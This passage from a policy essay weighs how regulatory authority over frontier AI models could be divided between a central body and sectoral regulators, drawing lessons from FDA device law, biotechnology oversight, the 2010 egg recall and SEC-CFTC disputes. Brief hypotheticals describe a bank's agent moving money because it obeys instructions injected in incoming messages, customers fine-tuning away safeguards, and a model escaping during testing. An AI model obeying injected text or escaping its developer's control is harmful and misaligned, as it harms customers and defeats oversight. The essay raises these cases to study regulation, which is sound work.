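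Supporters can reply that agencies can share the information they collect and still judge it independently. A developer would file each incident report or description of a new model once, through a common channel, and every agency with authority would receive it at the same time. An agency that needed more could send follow-up questions through the same channel, where the others would see the answers. This would spare the developer much of the repeated paperwork and make it harder to tell different agencies different things. Engineers would still have to spend time on each agency's tests, because separate testing is the reason for having a second agency.

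A common channel brings back some of the risk of shared failure. If the developer leaves a troubling result out of its report, every agency starts with the same omission. The channel is safest for facts that only the developer can supply, such as when an incident began or how much computing power went into training. Each agency would still have to check for itself what the model can do.

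## Whether a model can be overseen apart from its uses

If one agency oversees models and others oversee their uses, officials need a line between the two. They must be able to apply it quickly when something goes wrong, and companies must not be able to choose their regulator by rewording a label. People who think this line exists point to capabilities such as finding flaws in other people's software, which testers can measure before anyone has built a product. Sceptics reply that many faults depend on the setting. A model that follows every instruction it reads is convenient for editing documents but dangerous when it has access to a bank account.

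Each side is right about some cases. The four below are hard because the trouble sits close to the line or moves across it.

### A chatbot whose maker disclaims medical use

In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which explains test results and draws on health records that users upload. In its announcement, the company described the product as "not intended for diagnosis or treatment".

The disclaimer matters because American law defines a medical device largely by its intended use, such as diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The FDA's *Meaning of intended uses* (2021), in the Code of Federal Regulations, defines intended use as the "objective intent" of the people legally responsible for a product's labelling. Officials can infer that intent from what those people say, the product's design and the circumstances in which they distribute it. They can also consider whether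 the maker knows that people use the product for a purpose it neither labels nor advertises. Industry asked the FDA to count only promotional claims, but the agency refused, according to RAPS's *FDA finalizes long-awaited intended use rule*. A disclaimer is therefore evidence about intent, but not conclusive evidence.

The Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026), by two students, argues that ChatGPT Health meets the test for a medical device. OpenAI knows that people ask about their symptoms, and the paper treats the lack of guardrails against such questions as a deliberate design feature. The point about knowledge follows the rule closely, but the point about design is too broad, since it would also make a medical device of any general chatbot that didn't refuse health questions, and perhaps of a search engine.

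The FDA has avoided regulating general-purpose models. FDA staff wrote in *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024) that such models are not generally intended for use as devices, although a product that another company builds on one may be. When an FDA advisory committee discussed mental health chatbots in November 2025, its chair set aside "broadly available generative AI tools", according to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). Two months later, then-commissioner Marty Makary said of tools that simply provide information, such as ChatGPT and Google, that "we're not going to outrun that lion" (Fox Business' *FDA commissioner says non-medical-grade wearable data exempt from regulation*). But the guidance the agency issued that month on software that supports clinical decisions left in place its policies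 on software that advises patients, as the law firm McDermott's *FDA loosens the reins* points out.

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. The consultancy Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) quotes the paper's central principle, that the agency "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices". Reviewers would evaluate the finished product as patients or doctors use it, and they would still treat an instruction as an instruction if the product added "talk to your doctor". The paper does not settle which products are devices, according to the law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The agency describes the paper as a request for comments and has left open whether it would need new legal powers.

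The FDA could probably claim authority over a chatbot marketed for health, and could then order changes or stop its sale, but it isn't required to claim that authority. The FTC can act if the maker's advertising misleads people. In the EU, a product's medical purpose depends mainly on what the manufacturer states in its labels, instructions and advertising, so a disclaimer probably matters more there than in the US. The AI Office supervises a developer's own chatbot, but if the chatbot isn't a medical device, the AI Act's duties for high-risk medical products usually won't apply.

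The test works much better for companies that want to sell a medical product. In December 2025 the FDA cleared UpDoc, which its maker calls the first cleared device to use a patient-facing language model. Innolitics describes it as a conversational interface to a fixed protocol, supervised by a clinician. The maker of this narrow product made an honest medical claim and went through review, while a company with a far broader product and a disclaimer has not had to. This difference gives companies a reason to stay vague about what their products are for.

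### A bank's agent with a flaw in the model

Suppose a bank's AI agent transfers customers' money without permission because the underlying model treats text in an incoming message as an instruction. American law requires the bank to investigate and correct errors in electronic transfers from consumers' accounts, and the bank's supervisor can order it to switch the agent off. Under the Bank Service Company Act of 1962, federal supervisors can also examine companies that perform certain services for banks. It is unclear whether selling access to a general-purpose model is such a service, and no federal agency has clear power to make a developer retrain a model.

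EU authorities can act more directly on the developer. The Digital Operational Resilience Act lets European financial authorities oversee technology suppliers that they designate as critical to the financial sector. These authorities can make recommendations to a supplier, and national authorities can, as a last resort, tell banks to stop using the supplier. The AI Office can require changes to the model itself, but only if the developer has broken its duties or the model poses a systemic risk. A flaw that costs a few hundred customers their savings might not meet either condition. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses covers credit scoring but not an agent that makes payments. Neither the AI Office nor the bank supervisor may therefore be able to require the developer to fix such a flaw.

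The bank may not need to wait for a better model, because it can cap the agent's payments or make customers confirm each one, and its supervisor can require either measure the same day. It therefore makes sense to send the case to the bank supervisor first, even though the flaw is in the model. The central body is needed when the same flaw appears at several banks, but it will learn this only if the supervisors tell it.

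Medical device makers are in the same position as the bank. FDA staff point out that a manufacturer using off-the-shelf software gives up control over how that software changes, yet remains responsible for the device's safety. The law firm Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that a third party's model may determine when a product refuses a request, while the device maker has limited access to information about the model. The FDA's discussion paper raises the possibility of a partial remedy, a voluntary master file. A developer would give the agency confidential details, such as where its training data came from and how the model fails in health care, and device makers could refer to the file with the developer's permission. Bank supervisors could copy the idea. But the FDA notes that developers have "limited incentive to disclose",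 and a file would not give the agency any power to have the model repaired.

### A model that a customer has altered

A customer that trains a model further on its own data may weaken the model's safeguards, on purpose or by accident. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines treat the customer as the provider of a new model only if the further training used more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Removing safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that, so the customer normally has no duties for the altered model. A national authority can still supervise any product the customer builds on it, and the original developer is responsible for the version it released.

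American law has no general rule on who becomes responsible. The FDA's rule on intended use partly addresses this for devices by requiring a seller who intends a product for a different purpose from its supplier's to label it for the new purpose. That would cover a firm that turned an office assistant into a diagnostic tool, but it would do little about a firm that removed the safeguards without changing the purpose.

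Who can fix the altered model depends on where it runs. If the customer trains and runs it on the developer's servers, the developer can shut it down, and an agency with power over the developer can require the shutdown. If the customer has downloaded the weights, only the customer can repair or delete that copy, and by then others may have copies too. An agency could still order the developer to make its next model harder to alter, but that would not fix the altered model.

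No agency is responsible for the altered model itself. Officials can easily apply a computing threshold, but it measures how much computing the customer used to alter the model, while the danger depends on what changed. A rule based on whether the safeguards still work would track the danger more closely, but somebody would have to test each altered model, and customers make very large numbers of them. Testing only those that customers distribute widely would be a reasonable compromise.

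### An agent that works across several sectors

A woman might ask an agent to sort out her father's affairs after his hospital stay. The agent could read his discharge notes, set a schedule for his pills, pay the hospital from his savings and apply for a disability benefit. In the United States, the FDA might have authority over the pill schedule. Bank supervisors oversee the bank but usually not a customer's own agent, and the benefits agency can reject the application. Covington reports that the FDA regards some agents as possible medical devices, depending on what they do, and has not proposed a separate framework for them. In the EU, the AI Office would supervise the agent under the AI Act if the agent's maker had also developed the model. Otherwise, supervision would fall mainly to a national authority.

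Suppose the agent misreads one line of the notes and concludes that the father can no longer live alone. It then applies for the wrong benefit and pays a deposit to a care home. The bank processes a valid payment and the benefits agency receives a properly completed form, so neither regulator would find a fault in its own field. Each American agency could correct its own part of the task, but none clearly has the power to order a fix to the agent as a whole.

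Moving the line between model and use would not help here, because one use has several regulators. One agency would need authority over the AI agent as a product, and the other agencies would need access to a record of the agent's actions. Giving that job to a central body for models would expand its remit beyond dangerous capabilities into much of consumer protection.

### How the United States divided biotechnology

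American officials have divided oversight of a general-purpose technology before. By the early 1980s companies could use genetic engineering to make medicines, crops and microbes, and a White House working group had to decide whether existing law was good enough. The result was the Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology* (1986).

The working group decided that existing statutes were mostly adequate, with some added requirements for microbes. It argued that existing laws would protect the public sooner than new ones, and it thought no single statute would work because different agencies already regulated the products' various uses. The decision rested on the assumption that the process of genetic engineering itself posed no special risks, according to the Pew Initiative on Food and Biotechnology's *Guide to U.S. Regulation of Genetically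 Modified Food and Agricultural Biotechnology Products*. The case for leaving AI to existing regulators rests on much the same assumption.

A product's use determined which agency oversaw it. The FDA oversaw drugs, medical devices and most food, the EPA oversaw microbial pesticides and many other microbes, and the Agriculture Department (USDA) oversaw plants and most animal vaccines. The framework assigned each use to one agency where possible and otherwise named a lead agency. The agencies agreed to seek common definitions, to review products with comparable rigour and to let their scientists take part in one another's reviews.

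This worked well for products that resembled older ones. The FDA had approved engineered insulin as a drug in 1982 and could keep treating such medicines as drugs. For corn that makes its own insecticide, USDA reviews the plant, the EPA the insecticide and the FDA the food. Americans have eaten food from engineered crops since the 1990s with no established harm to health from the engineering itself. That record is reassuring about the products, but it can't show how much the framework contributed.

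Dividing authority by use failed when a product approved for one use ended up in another. In 1998 the EPA allowed an engineered corn called StarLink in animal feed but not in human food, because it might cause allergic reactions. Two years later it was found in taco shells, and a large recall followed. Grain handlers could not reliably separate StarLink from other corn, just as developers cannot reliably keep a general chatbot from answering medical questions.

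### Organisms that did not fit the statutes

The old statutes had categories such as "drug" and "plant pest", and agencies had to fit new organisms into them.

| Organism | How officials classified it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AquAdvantage salmon, engineered to grow faster | The added DNA is an animal drug | The FDA approved it in 2015 |
| GloFish, a fluorescent aquarium fish | The same reasoning could apply | The FDA declined to regulate it in 2003 |
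| Mosquito released to reduce mosquito numbers | A pesticide, under a 2017 policy | The EPA took over from the FDA |
| Herbicide-tolerant bluegrass made without plant-pest DNA | Not a plant pest | USDA decided in 2011 that its rules on engineered plants did not apply |

The FDA spent about twenty years reviewing the genetically engineered salmon. Animal drug law let the agency ask whether the added DNA was safe for the fish and for people who ate it, but the public worried mainly that the fish would escape and breed with wild salmon. In 2019 a federal court in California accepted that the FDA could regulate engineered animals under this law. In 2020 the same court ruled that the agency had not properly assessed the environmental consequences of an escape. The FDA had the legal power, but another agency knew more about wild fish. The approach can still work, since the FDA used it in 2025 to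 approve pigs edited to resist a common virus.

The engineered mosquito is more like the medical chatbot. Under the 2017 policy, the EPA regulates it if its maker intends to reduce the number of mosquitoes, and the FDA regulates it if its maker intends to prevent a human disease, though most people would regard these as the same goal.

Later administrations clarified the framework without replacing the statutes it rests on. In 2015 the White House told the three agencies to update it, because the framework's complexity confused the public and burdened small companies. The update came out in January 2017. The National Academies' *Preparing for Future Products of Biotechnology* (2017) still raised the question of whether every expected product would fit the agencies' categories and, if not, who would regulate the rest.

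### Twenty years to change one rule

The bluegrass escaped regulation because a 1987 rule from APHIS, USDA's plant health service, covered an engineered plant only if its developer had used material from a plant pest. Nearly all developers used such material at the time, so the rule covered most engineered plants, but newer methods did not require such material.

Congress had given USDA a broader power over harmful weeds in 2000, but APHIS lists weeds by species or variety. The law firm Hogan Lovells' *Federal district judge vacates key provisions of US Department of Agriculture* explains that this means an engineered plant counts as a harmful weed only if its ordinary relative does. An engineered plant could therefore fall outside both sets of rules.

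APHIS knew this, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Summary Judgment* (2024) describes its attempts to respond. The agency announced a review in 2004 and proposed a rule in 2008 that would have used the weed power, but withdrew it in 2015 after receiving more than 88,000 comments. In January 2017 it proposed another rule, admitting that looking only at plant-pest risk was "not sufficient to properly identify all risks", but withdrew it that November. Under the rule it adopted in 2020, APHIS assessed plants by their new trait and exempted many that breeders could have produced conventionally, but the rule did not use the weed power. At least 99 engineered plants received exemptions, according to ISAAA's *US Court Overturns USDA Ruling on Genetically Engineered Plants* (2024).

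On 2 December 2024 Judge James Donato set the rule aside. He found that APHIS had believed for over a decade that it should use the weed power, then did the opposite without addressing its own earlier concerns. By March 2025 APHIS had restarted its older procedures, returning to the approach it had called insufficient eight years before.

All of this happened inside one agency, so it is weak evidence against dividing authority among several. It is better evidence against defining what the law covers by a technical feature, such as training compute, that only tends to accompany the danger. If AI developers got around a compute threshold, as plant developers got around the plant-pest rule, an agency might need years to revise the threshold.

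### Regulating the product or the technology

The EU took the opposite approach to biotechnology and based review on the technique used. In 2018 its highest court held that the law on genetically modified organisms covered newer gene-edited plants, while plants that breeders had altered with radiation remained exempt. New products could not escape review as the bluegrass did, but harmless ones faced heavy requirements, which the EU has since moved to loosen.

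American policy, too, always covered more than products. From the mid-1970s the National Institutes of Health (NIH) had guidelines for laboratory work with recombinant DNA, whatever product might come of it. They bound institutions that received NIH money, required the director's approval for a few kinds of experiment, and became less strict as scientists learned more. The NIH therefore oversaw the technology at the research stage, and sectoral agencies took over when a product approached the market. This resembles having a central body oversee AI models and sectoral regulators oversee their uses. It suggests that the split can work where the early danger is the same for every later use.

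Biotechnology products, however, are separate objects once they leave the laboratory. Farmers could go on planting engineered corn if the FDA withdrew an engineered drug, but if a developer withdraws a model, the bank's agent and the medical chatbot may both stop working. Repairs made for one use can also affect others. A developer that makes its model more reluctant to discuss doses, to satisfy a medical regulator, may also make it less useful to a poison control centre. This is a strong reason to have one office decide on changes to the model and to require that office to consult the affected sectoral regulators first.

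A model can also change after a regulator has approved a product built on it, whereas an approved drug stays much the same. Lawyers and consultants have noticed this problem in the FDA's plans. Lenz (2026) observes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that quality rules require manufacturers to verify a device again when they change its design, but a generative AI product may drift without a design change. Innolitics notes that the developer of the underlying model may change it without the device maker's involvement, and has proposed rerunning a device's tests every night to catch this. As of November 2024, the FDA had never authorised an AI device whose model keeps learning in use. A medical regulator can insist on a frozen version, but the developer may retire that version when it releases the next one. Device makers and their regulators would then need advance warning, which a central body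 could require developers to give.

Published weights resemble engineered plants more closely, because both can spread beyond their owner's control. After pollen from engineered plants contaminated other crops, APHIS suggested in 2007 that developers keep better records, prepare for accidental releases and leave minimum distances between test sites and nearby fields. The next year, Congress told the agency to act on those suggestions. Developers of open models can also keep records and make plans, but published weights have no equivalent of a distance between fields. An agency that wants to prevent their spread therefore has to act before the developer publishes them.

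## Whether divided authority leaves gaps: the evidence from food safety

A danger can go unnoticed where one agency's work stops and another's starts, even when every product has a regulator. American food safety is a good place to look for such gaps because several agencies have shared the work for generations and auditors have often examined the results.

According to GAO's *Food Safety* (2025), 15 federal agencies administer at least 30 laws on food safety and quality. Two of them do most of the inspecting. The Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), part of USDA, oversees meat, poultry, catfish and egg products such as liquid egg. The FDA oversees nearly everything else.

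The FDA and FSIS split oversight of some ordinary foods. The FDA oversees frozen cheese pizza, while FSIS oversees pepperoni pizza. A ham sandwich with two slices of bread is normally the FDA's responsibility, but FSIS oversees it if the maker leaves off the top slice. For whole eggs, the FDA has traditionally overseen the farm, while FSIS checks the temperature at which companies store the eggs.

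| | FSIS | FDA |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the food supply | Most of the remaining fifth | Nearly 80% |
| Facilities | About 7,100 | About 75,000 in the US and 125,000 abroad |
| Inspection staff | About 6,500 (2023) | 432 (2024) |
| Minimum frequency in the US | Once per production shift, plus every carcass at slaughter | Every three years at high-risk facilities, every five at others |

An FSIS inspector visits the pepperoni pizza plant at least once a shift, while the cheese pizza plant may go years without an FDA inspection. FSIS visits so often because of how it has long interpreted its statutes, not because anyone has found that pepperoni pizza needs hundreds of times more attention than cheese. The FDA also pays states to do some inspections, so its staff figure understates the effort, but it still missed its legal targets for domestic inspections between 2018 and 2023. Abroad, it averaged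 917 inspections a year against a target of 19,200.

### The egg recall of 2010

In 1999 FSIS and the FDA agreed on a plan to eliminate eggs as a source of illness from *Salmonella* Enteritidis by 2010. The FDA would be responsible for the barns where hens lay, and FSIS for the facilities that pack and process the eggs. Two other USDA agencies worked with egg companies. The Agricultural Marketing Service (AMS) graded eggs for quality, for a fee, and APHIS, which also regulates genetically engineered plants, ran a laboratory that identified strains of *Salmonella*.

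In July 2010 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) noticed a sustained national rise in *Salmonella* infections. CDC (2010) later estimated that the outbreak caused about 1,939 reported illnesses. Doctors and laboratories reported 3,578 from May to November, but based on the previous five years, about 1,639 would have occurred anyway. CDC has estimated that 29 *Salmonella* illnesses occur for each one that a laboratory detects. If that ratio held here, the eggs made more than 50,000 people ill.

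Wright County Egg, in Galt, Iowa, began a recall on 13 August and expanded it five days later. Hillandale Farms of Iowa followed on 20 August. Together they recalled more than 500 million eggs. The FDA then took nearly 600 samples at the two companies and found bacteria matching the outbreak strain in 11 of them, including some from Wright's feed mill. The mill had supplied feed for young hens that went to both companies.

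The FDA had never inspected Wright's barns. USDA, however, had graders at a Wright packing plant seven days a week, according to *USDA Knew of Egg Farm Problems But Failed To Act* (Mundy and Tomson, 2010). Daily sanitation reports seen by The Wall Street Journal recorded bugs and overflowing trash. On 4 May a grader wrote that "flies need to be controlled", according to CBS News, and other graders repeatedly noted broken shells and yolk on the equipment.

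Iowa state inspectors had visited too, making a 15-minute courtesy call in mid-April. They decided that a full inspection was unnecessary because a "full time USDA inspector" was on site. CBS News found that this inspector was a grader who looked for cracked shells and was not allowed to walk through the henhouse.

The main official inquiry, the USDA Office of Inspector General's *USDA Controls Over Shell Egg Inspections* (2012), found that two USDA agencies knew of problems in the company's barns before the recall but did not tell the FDA. APHIS's laboratory had learned more than four months before the recall that the barns were positive for *Salmonella* Enteritidis. Two weeks before the recall, an AMS official who went into the barns to check whether the hens had enough space saw rodents and deep manure, which the FDA later named among the probable causes of the contamination.

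### Why the FDA did not find out

APHIS had promised confidentiality to everyone who sent it samples. Its officials worried that if their laboratory alone had to report results, egg companies would use another one. AMS officials had no instructions to report dirty barns and regarded their work as a check on quality. FSIS, which was supposed to lead on food safety within USDA, considered whole eggs the FDA's responsibility. Apart from a joint risk assessment in 2005, it had no written record of coordinating with the FDA on whole eggs since July 2000.

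Mundy and Tomson reported that USDA and the FDA had a formal agreement to share information about sanitary problems, but the FDA said it never heard about the dirt and mould at Wright. The FDA had also failed to ask for the most useful facts. Its 2009 egg rule required large producers to test for *Salmonella*, but not to report a positive result to the agency as long as they took the required steps.

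The laboratory result would have been far more valuable than the auditor's observations. APHIS had it by mid-April, and illnesses began to rise in May, so the FDA could have visited before most people got sick. The auditor saw the barns when the outbreak was already near its peak. Even the laboratory result might not have been enough, because a positive barn sample does not prove that the eggs are contaminated, and an AMS inspector said such sanitation problems were common. The inspector general claimed only that sharing the information might have limited the recall.

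Lack of authority explains much less. Neither the FDA nor FSIS went into the barns, though the FDA's power to do so was never in doubt. In October 2011 USDA's lawyers concluded that FSIS could have inspected them too, at least where they adjoined a packing plant, in coordination with the FDA. FSIS officials replied that the law also let them choose not to.

In 2010 neither agency could order a recall, a gap that Food Safety News' *Egg on their faces* (2010) criticized. Congress gave the FDA that power in January 2011. But both companies recalled their eggs voluntarily, so an order would have helped only if the FDA had known enough to issue it earlier.

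There were also no rules for packing plants, though FSIS could have written them. It promised sanitation standards in 1999, and in 2001 it found that 17 of the 58 plants it visited were in "less than fair" condition, but by 2012 it still had no standards. An AMS official told the auditors that he had once seen eggs packed where sewage was coming up through a floor drain. He stopped the company from using the USDA grade mark on those eggs, but it went on packing ungraded eggs there.

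The same communication failure happened again within three months. In November 2010 an Ohio company recalled 288,000 eggs, 94% of which carried the USDA grade mark. CIDRAP News' *USDA audit finds communication glitches in egg recalls* (2011) reports that neither the producer nor the FDA had told the graders about possible contamination. AMS then began requiring its customers to tell graders about positive tests, and in 2011 it set up an online system with the FDA for reporting contaminated eggs and serious sanitation problems. At the end of 2012 the inspector general was still asking how USDA would share APHIS's laboratory results.

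Three of the four federal agencies with a role in egg safety, APHIS, AMS and FSIS, belonged to the same department. APHIS did not tell the other two or the FDA about the positive test, so putting all four agencies in one department would not have been enough. This fits Freeman and Rossi's warning, in Jotwell's summary of their article, that merging agencies would probably reproduce the same coordination problems inside "ever-larger bureaucracies".

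An office that tests AI models could face the same difficulty as APHIS's laboratory. CAISI's deeper checks depend on developers volunteering, and some would probably stop if the results went straight to a regulator. APHIS officials said they would not object to sharing results if every public and private laboratory had to do so. The equivalent for AI would be to require developers to report dangerous findings no matter who ran the test.

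### What GAO has found since 2007

In 2007, GAO added food safety to its high-risk list, a register of federal activities in serious need of reform. It had complained for decades that divided oversight led to inconsistent inspections, poor coordination and waste. It had also recommended several times that a single body take over, according to FoodNavigator's *Agency consolidation shown to improve food safety* (2005).

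Later GAO put more emphasis on planning. In 2016 it changed the title of its entry from "revamping" federal oversight to "improving" it, according to Food Engineering's *GAO believes federal oversight of food safety is disjointed* (2016). In 2017 it asked the White House to write a national strategy that would provide for lasting leadership, identify the resources needed and set out how to monitor progress. In January 2025 budget officials told GAO that there were no plans for one.

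The agencies' results are poor by their own standards. The FDA narrowly missed its targets for three kinds of infection. Its *Salmonella* target, for instance, was no more than 14.0 laboratory-diagnosed cases per 100,000 people, and there were 14.5. FSIS did much worse. It aimed for a 4% fall in the proportion of poultry samples containing the types of *Salmonella* that commonly make people ill, and the proportion rose by 22%.

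Divided authority is a weak explanation for that failure, because FSIS alone oversees poultry plants and has inspectors in them on every shift. GAO attributes part of the wider problem to priorities within FSIS, which concentrated on new *Salmonella* rules for raw poultry and had not updated some other standards, such as those for *Campylobacter*, since 2018 or earlier.

GAO's latest findings also concern the performance of a single agency, the FDA. In January, GAO's *Food Safety* (2026) credited the FDA with nine rules under the 2011 food safety law but called for further action to carry out the law and assess its results. The following month, GAO's *Overseeing Food and Drug Safety is Getting Harder at FDA* (2026) described a decade of staff shortages and growing duties. A national strategy could direct money to the agency that needs it most, but redrawing the boundaries between agencies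 would not by itself add inspectors.

GAO's audits are good evidence that coordination is poor and that many people still get sick from food. They can't show how many of those illnesses divided oversight causes, because nobody can observe how many people would get sick if the United States had a single food agency.

### Agreeing on a handover before the product exists

In 2018, companies were preparing to sell meat grown from animal cells in tanks. The FDA had a claim to jurisdiction because the process resembled other food technologies it oversaw, and USDA had one because the result was meat. Jurisdiction became "a hotly debated topic", according to FDA Law Blog's *USDA and FDA Publish the Terms of Their Joint Regulation*. The two agencies announced a settlement that November and signed a formal agreement in March 2019, four years before anyone could sell the product in the United States.

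The agreement, published by the FDA, transfers oversight from the FDA to FSIS at harvest, when a company removes the grown cells from the tank. Before then, the FDA consults the producer about its methods and oversees the collection, storage and growth of the cells. From harvest onwards, FSIS inspects the plant and approves the labels. The FDA must give FSIS the information it needs to decide whether the cells can be made into meat with a USDA mark.

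A clear division of responsibility can't be the newer agreement's only advantage, because the 1999 egg plan also had one, at the barn door. The newer agreement also requires the agencies to communicate. If either agency finds conditions that could contaminate the food, it must tell the other, and they work on the problem together. An agency that can't do its part must say so immediately, which the FDA never did about the henhouses. Each agency has a named liaison officer.

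But each agency also promises to stay out of activities that only the other regulates and to rely on the other's process for information. Iowa's inspectors relied on a USDA employee in much the same way. The agreement creates no enforceable obligations, and either agency can leave on 60 days' notice.

An early GAO review of the arrangement, *Food Safety* (2020), found that the FDA and USDA had no way to track progress towards goals such as common principles for labels. They had also decided that the FDA would oversee cell-grown seafood other than catfish, but had not announced it. They announced this within months. Their working groups also improved, and when FDA staff were overloaded, USDA staff took over some of the drafting on labels. The agencies were due to review their agreement by March 2022, but in December 2025 a revised version was still waiting for their approval.

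USDA approved the first sales of cultivated meat in 2023. In November 2026 Upside Foods began selling cultivated chicken on a commercial scale to restaurants, company canteens and universities in California (Ataman, 2026, *Cultivated meat company Upside Foods reaches commercial-scale launch*). Its tanks can produce more than a million pounds a year. The agreement gave companies a workable way to bring their products to market, but until now sales were so small that a mistake at the handover between the agencies might have gone unnoticed.

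The agreement between the two federal agencies on cell-cultured meat also left states free to set their own policies. Florida and Texas have banned the product, and a federal appeals court upheld Florida's ban, ruling that federal inspection law does not override it (Protein Report, *Florida cell-cultured meat ban survives federal preemption challenge*, 2026). A similar agreement on AI could likewise leave developers subject to different laws in different states.

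Harvest is a convenient boundary because each batch of cells is harvested only once. The nearest equivalent for a frontier model is its release, but the developer keeps changing the model afterwards. An agreement between a central body and sectoral regulators would therefore need a new handover with every major update.

### Countries that merged their food agencies

GAO's *Food Safety* (2005) looked at seven other countries that had consolidated food oversight to different degrees: Canada, Denmark, Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. After the reforms, regulators reduced overlapping inspections and focused on the greatest risks, according to California Healthline's *Consolidation of Food Safety Agencies Improved Regulation in Other Nations*.

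Those are improvements in how agencies work, but GAO could not show that people in the seven countries got sick less often as a result, and it did not estimate possible savings. None of the governments had formally analysed its own merger, so GAO relied heavily on the opinions of officials, some of whom now ran the new agencies. Countries also tend to reorganise after a scandal, when ministers are paying attention and money is easier to get, and the attention or the money could improve inspections without a merger.

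For a 2008 follow-up, Congress asked GAO how several countries and the EU measured the effectiveness of their reorganised food safety systems. CIDRAP News' *GAO looks abroad for food-safety oversight lessons* notes that GAO did not evaluate how well they managed those systems. The foreign mergers are therefore reasonable evidence that a single agency can cut duplicate inspections, but very weak evidence that it closes gaps in oversight.

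### When each agency leaves the problem to another

The law professor William Buzbee has a theory of why gaps can persist where many agencies could act. He calls the situation a regulatory commons, after the common pasture that herders overgraze because each bears only part of the damage. Regulators in this situation do too little rather than too much.

An agency that does nothing about a shared problem is unlikely to get the blame, since several others did nothing either. If it acts, it can't control the others, and their decisions may make its own rule ineffective. It would also have to defend changing the status quo, which is usually harder than leaving it alone. In the volunteer's dilemma, agencies hold back to avoid the cost of a test, but in Buzbee's account they may hold back even when acting costs little, because they would get little credit for it.

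FSIS and the Iowa inspectors fit this account well, because each assumed that someone else was overseeing the barns. The FDA fits it less well, because it was clearly responsible for the barns but had never visited them.

Frontier AI poses some risks that fit the pattern and others that do not:

| Risk | Does it fit? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| One flaw in a model causes small losses at banks, clinics and benefits offices | Yes | Each regulator sees a few cases and can expect another to approach the developer |
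| An agent makes a mistake that affects several sectors | Yes | Each agency can find its own part of the transaction in order |
| A model helps attackers break into widely used software | Partly | Many agencies have a stake, but the danger is prominent enough that some want the job |
| A bank's model rejects applicants unfairly | No | The lender's regulators have a clear duty and would get the blame |
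| A model escapes during the developer's own tests | No | No American sectoral regulator has clear authority over the developer |

A legislature could make one office responsible for collecting reports of flaws spread thinly across sectors and deciding whether to approach the developer. People would then know whom to blame if forty banks reported the same fault and nothing happened. In Iowa, the people who saw the flies and the manure were there to grade eggs and measure cages. The office would likewise need reports from officials who don't think of themselves as AI inspectors, such as a benefits auditor who notices that an agent keeps filling in the same box wrongly.

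Choosing a lead office would help much less if a model escaped during testing. Once the FDA knew about the Iowa barns, it could go in and take samples, but a federal office that heard about an escaped model would have few clear powers to make the developer let it investigate.

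## Whether merging agencies solves the problem: the evidence from finance

Merging agencies could help when they lose track of problems at the boundaries between them, because a merged agency has one head who can settle disputes and a firm with a hard-to-classify product has only one place to go. But Freeman and Rossi warn that the old problems reappear inside the new agency, and they apply this warning to the American financial regulators as well. They point to the Department of Homeland Security, which Congress assembled from what had been more than forty agencies after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Disputes over who investigates drug trafficking continued, partly because the Drug Enforcement Administration stayed outside the new department.

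Finance is a good test of this disagreement. The United States has refused for decades to merge two agencies that fight over who regulates the same products, while Britain merged nearly all its financial regulators and later split them again.

### Shares, futures and a ban that was meant to be temporary

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), created in 1934, oversees the markets in shares and bonds. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), created in 1974, oversees futures, which are agreements to buy or sell something at a set price on a set date. The boundary was clear when most futures were on crops such as wheat. But in 1974 Congress widened the legal definition of a commodity to cover virtually anything and gave the CFTC exclusive authority over futures, while preserving the SEC's existing authority over securities. As a result, both agencies could claim authority over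 futures on securities.

They were soon in dispute, as GAO's *CFTC and SEC* (2000) recounts. In 1975 the CFTC let the Chicago Board of Trade list futures on certificates backed by home mortgages. The SEC wrote to say that these contracts were securities, and the CFTC replied that they were futures. Six years later the SEC allowed another exchange to trade options on the same certificates. The Board of Trade sued, and a federal court stopped the trading until it could rule. (It eventually ruled against the SEC.)

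While the case was pending, the chairmen of the two agencies, John Shad and Philip Johnson, reached the Shad-Johnson accord, which Congress put into law in January 1983. It gave the SEC oversight of options on securities and the CFTC oversight of futures on broad share indexes. It banned futures on a single company's shares, which were the hardest case. The agencies meant the ban to be temporary and planned a joint study on lifting it. SEC officials told GAO that the study was due after five years but never happened, because the agencies had more urgent things to study after the market falls of 1987 and 1989. The ban lasted until the end of 2000.

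Congress made one substantial change to the accord. The agencies had proposed that the CFTC consult the SEC before approving a new index future, but Congress gave the SEC a veto. The veto did not close the market, since the CFTC had still approved 57 such contracts by January 2000, but it is not known how many contracts exchanges never proposed because of it.

The ban also created legal risk for swaps that investors arranged privately, outside the exchanges. In a swap, two parties exchange payments, such as a fixed sum for the return on a share. If a court had decided that one of these swaps was really a future, the ban would have made it illegal and unenforceable.

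In 2000 the agencies agreed to oversee futures on single shares and narrow indexes jointly, and Congress lifted the ban. According to a CFTC summary, the main test for telling broad indexes from narrow ones says a broad index must have at least ten securities, none with more than 30% of the weight, and the five largest must not exceed 60% together. A rise in one company's share price can therefore make a broad index narrow even though nobody has changed the contract, so the law tolerates brief breaches.

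The new futures did poorly. Walt Lukken, head of the futures industry's trade association, told the two agencies that only two exchanges ever registered to specialise in them and that neither survives (FIA, 2025). He concluded that "dual regulation does not work". Lukken worked for a Senate committee when Congress passed the law, but he also speaks for firms that would rather have one regulator. He acknowledged that others blame the margin rules, which set the deposit a trader must put down and followed the share market's practice instead of the futures market's. Demand may also have been weak. GAO found that in 1998 single-share futures made up less than 1% of futures trading abroad, where no such joint regime existed. The episode is a warning about joint oversight, but it can't show that a single regulator would have made the product popular.

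### Dividing swaps in 2010

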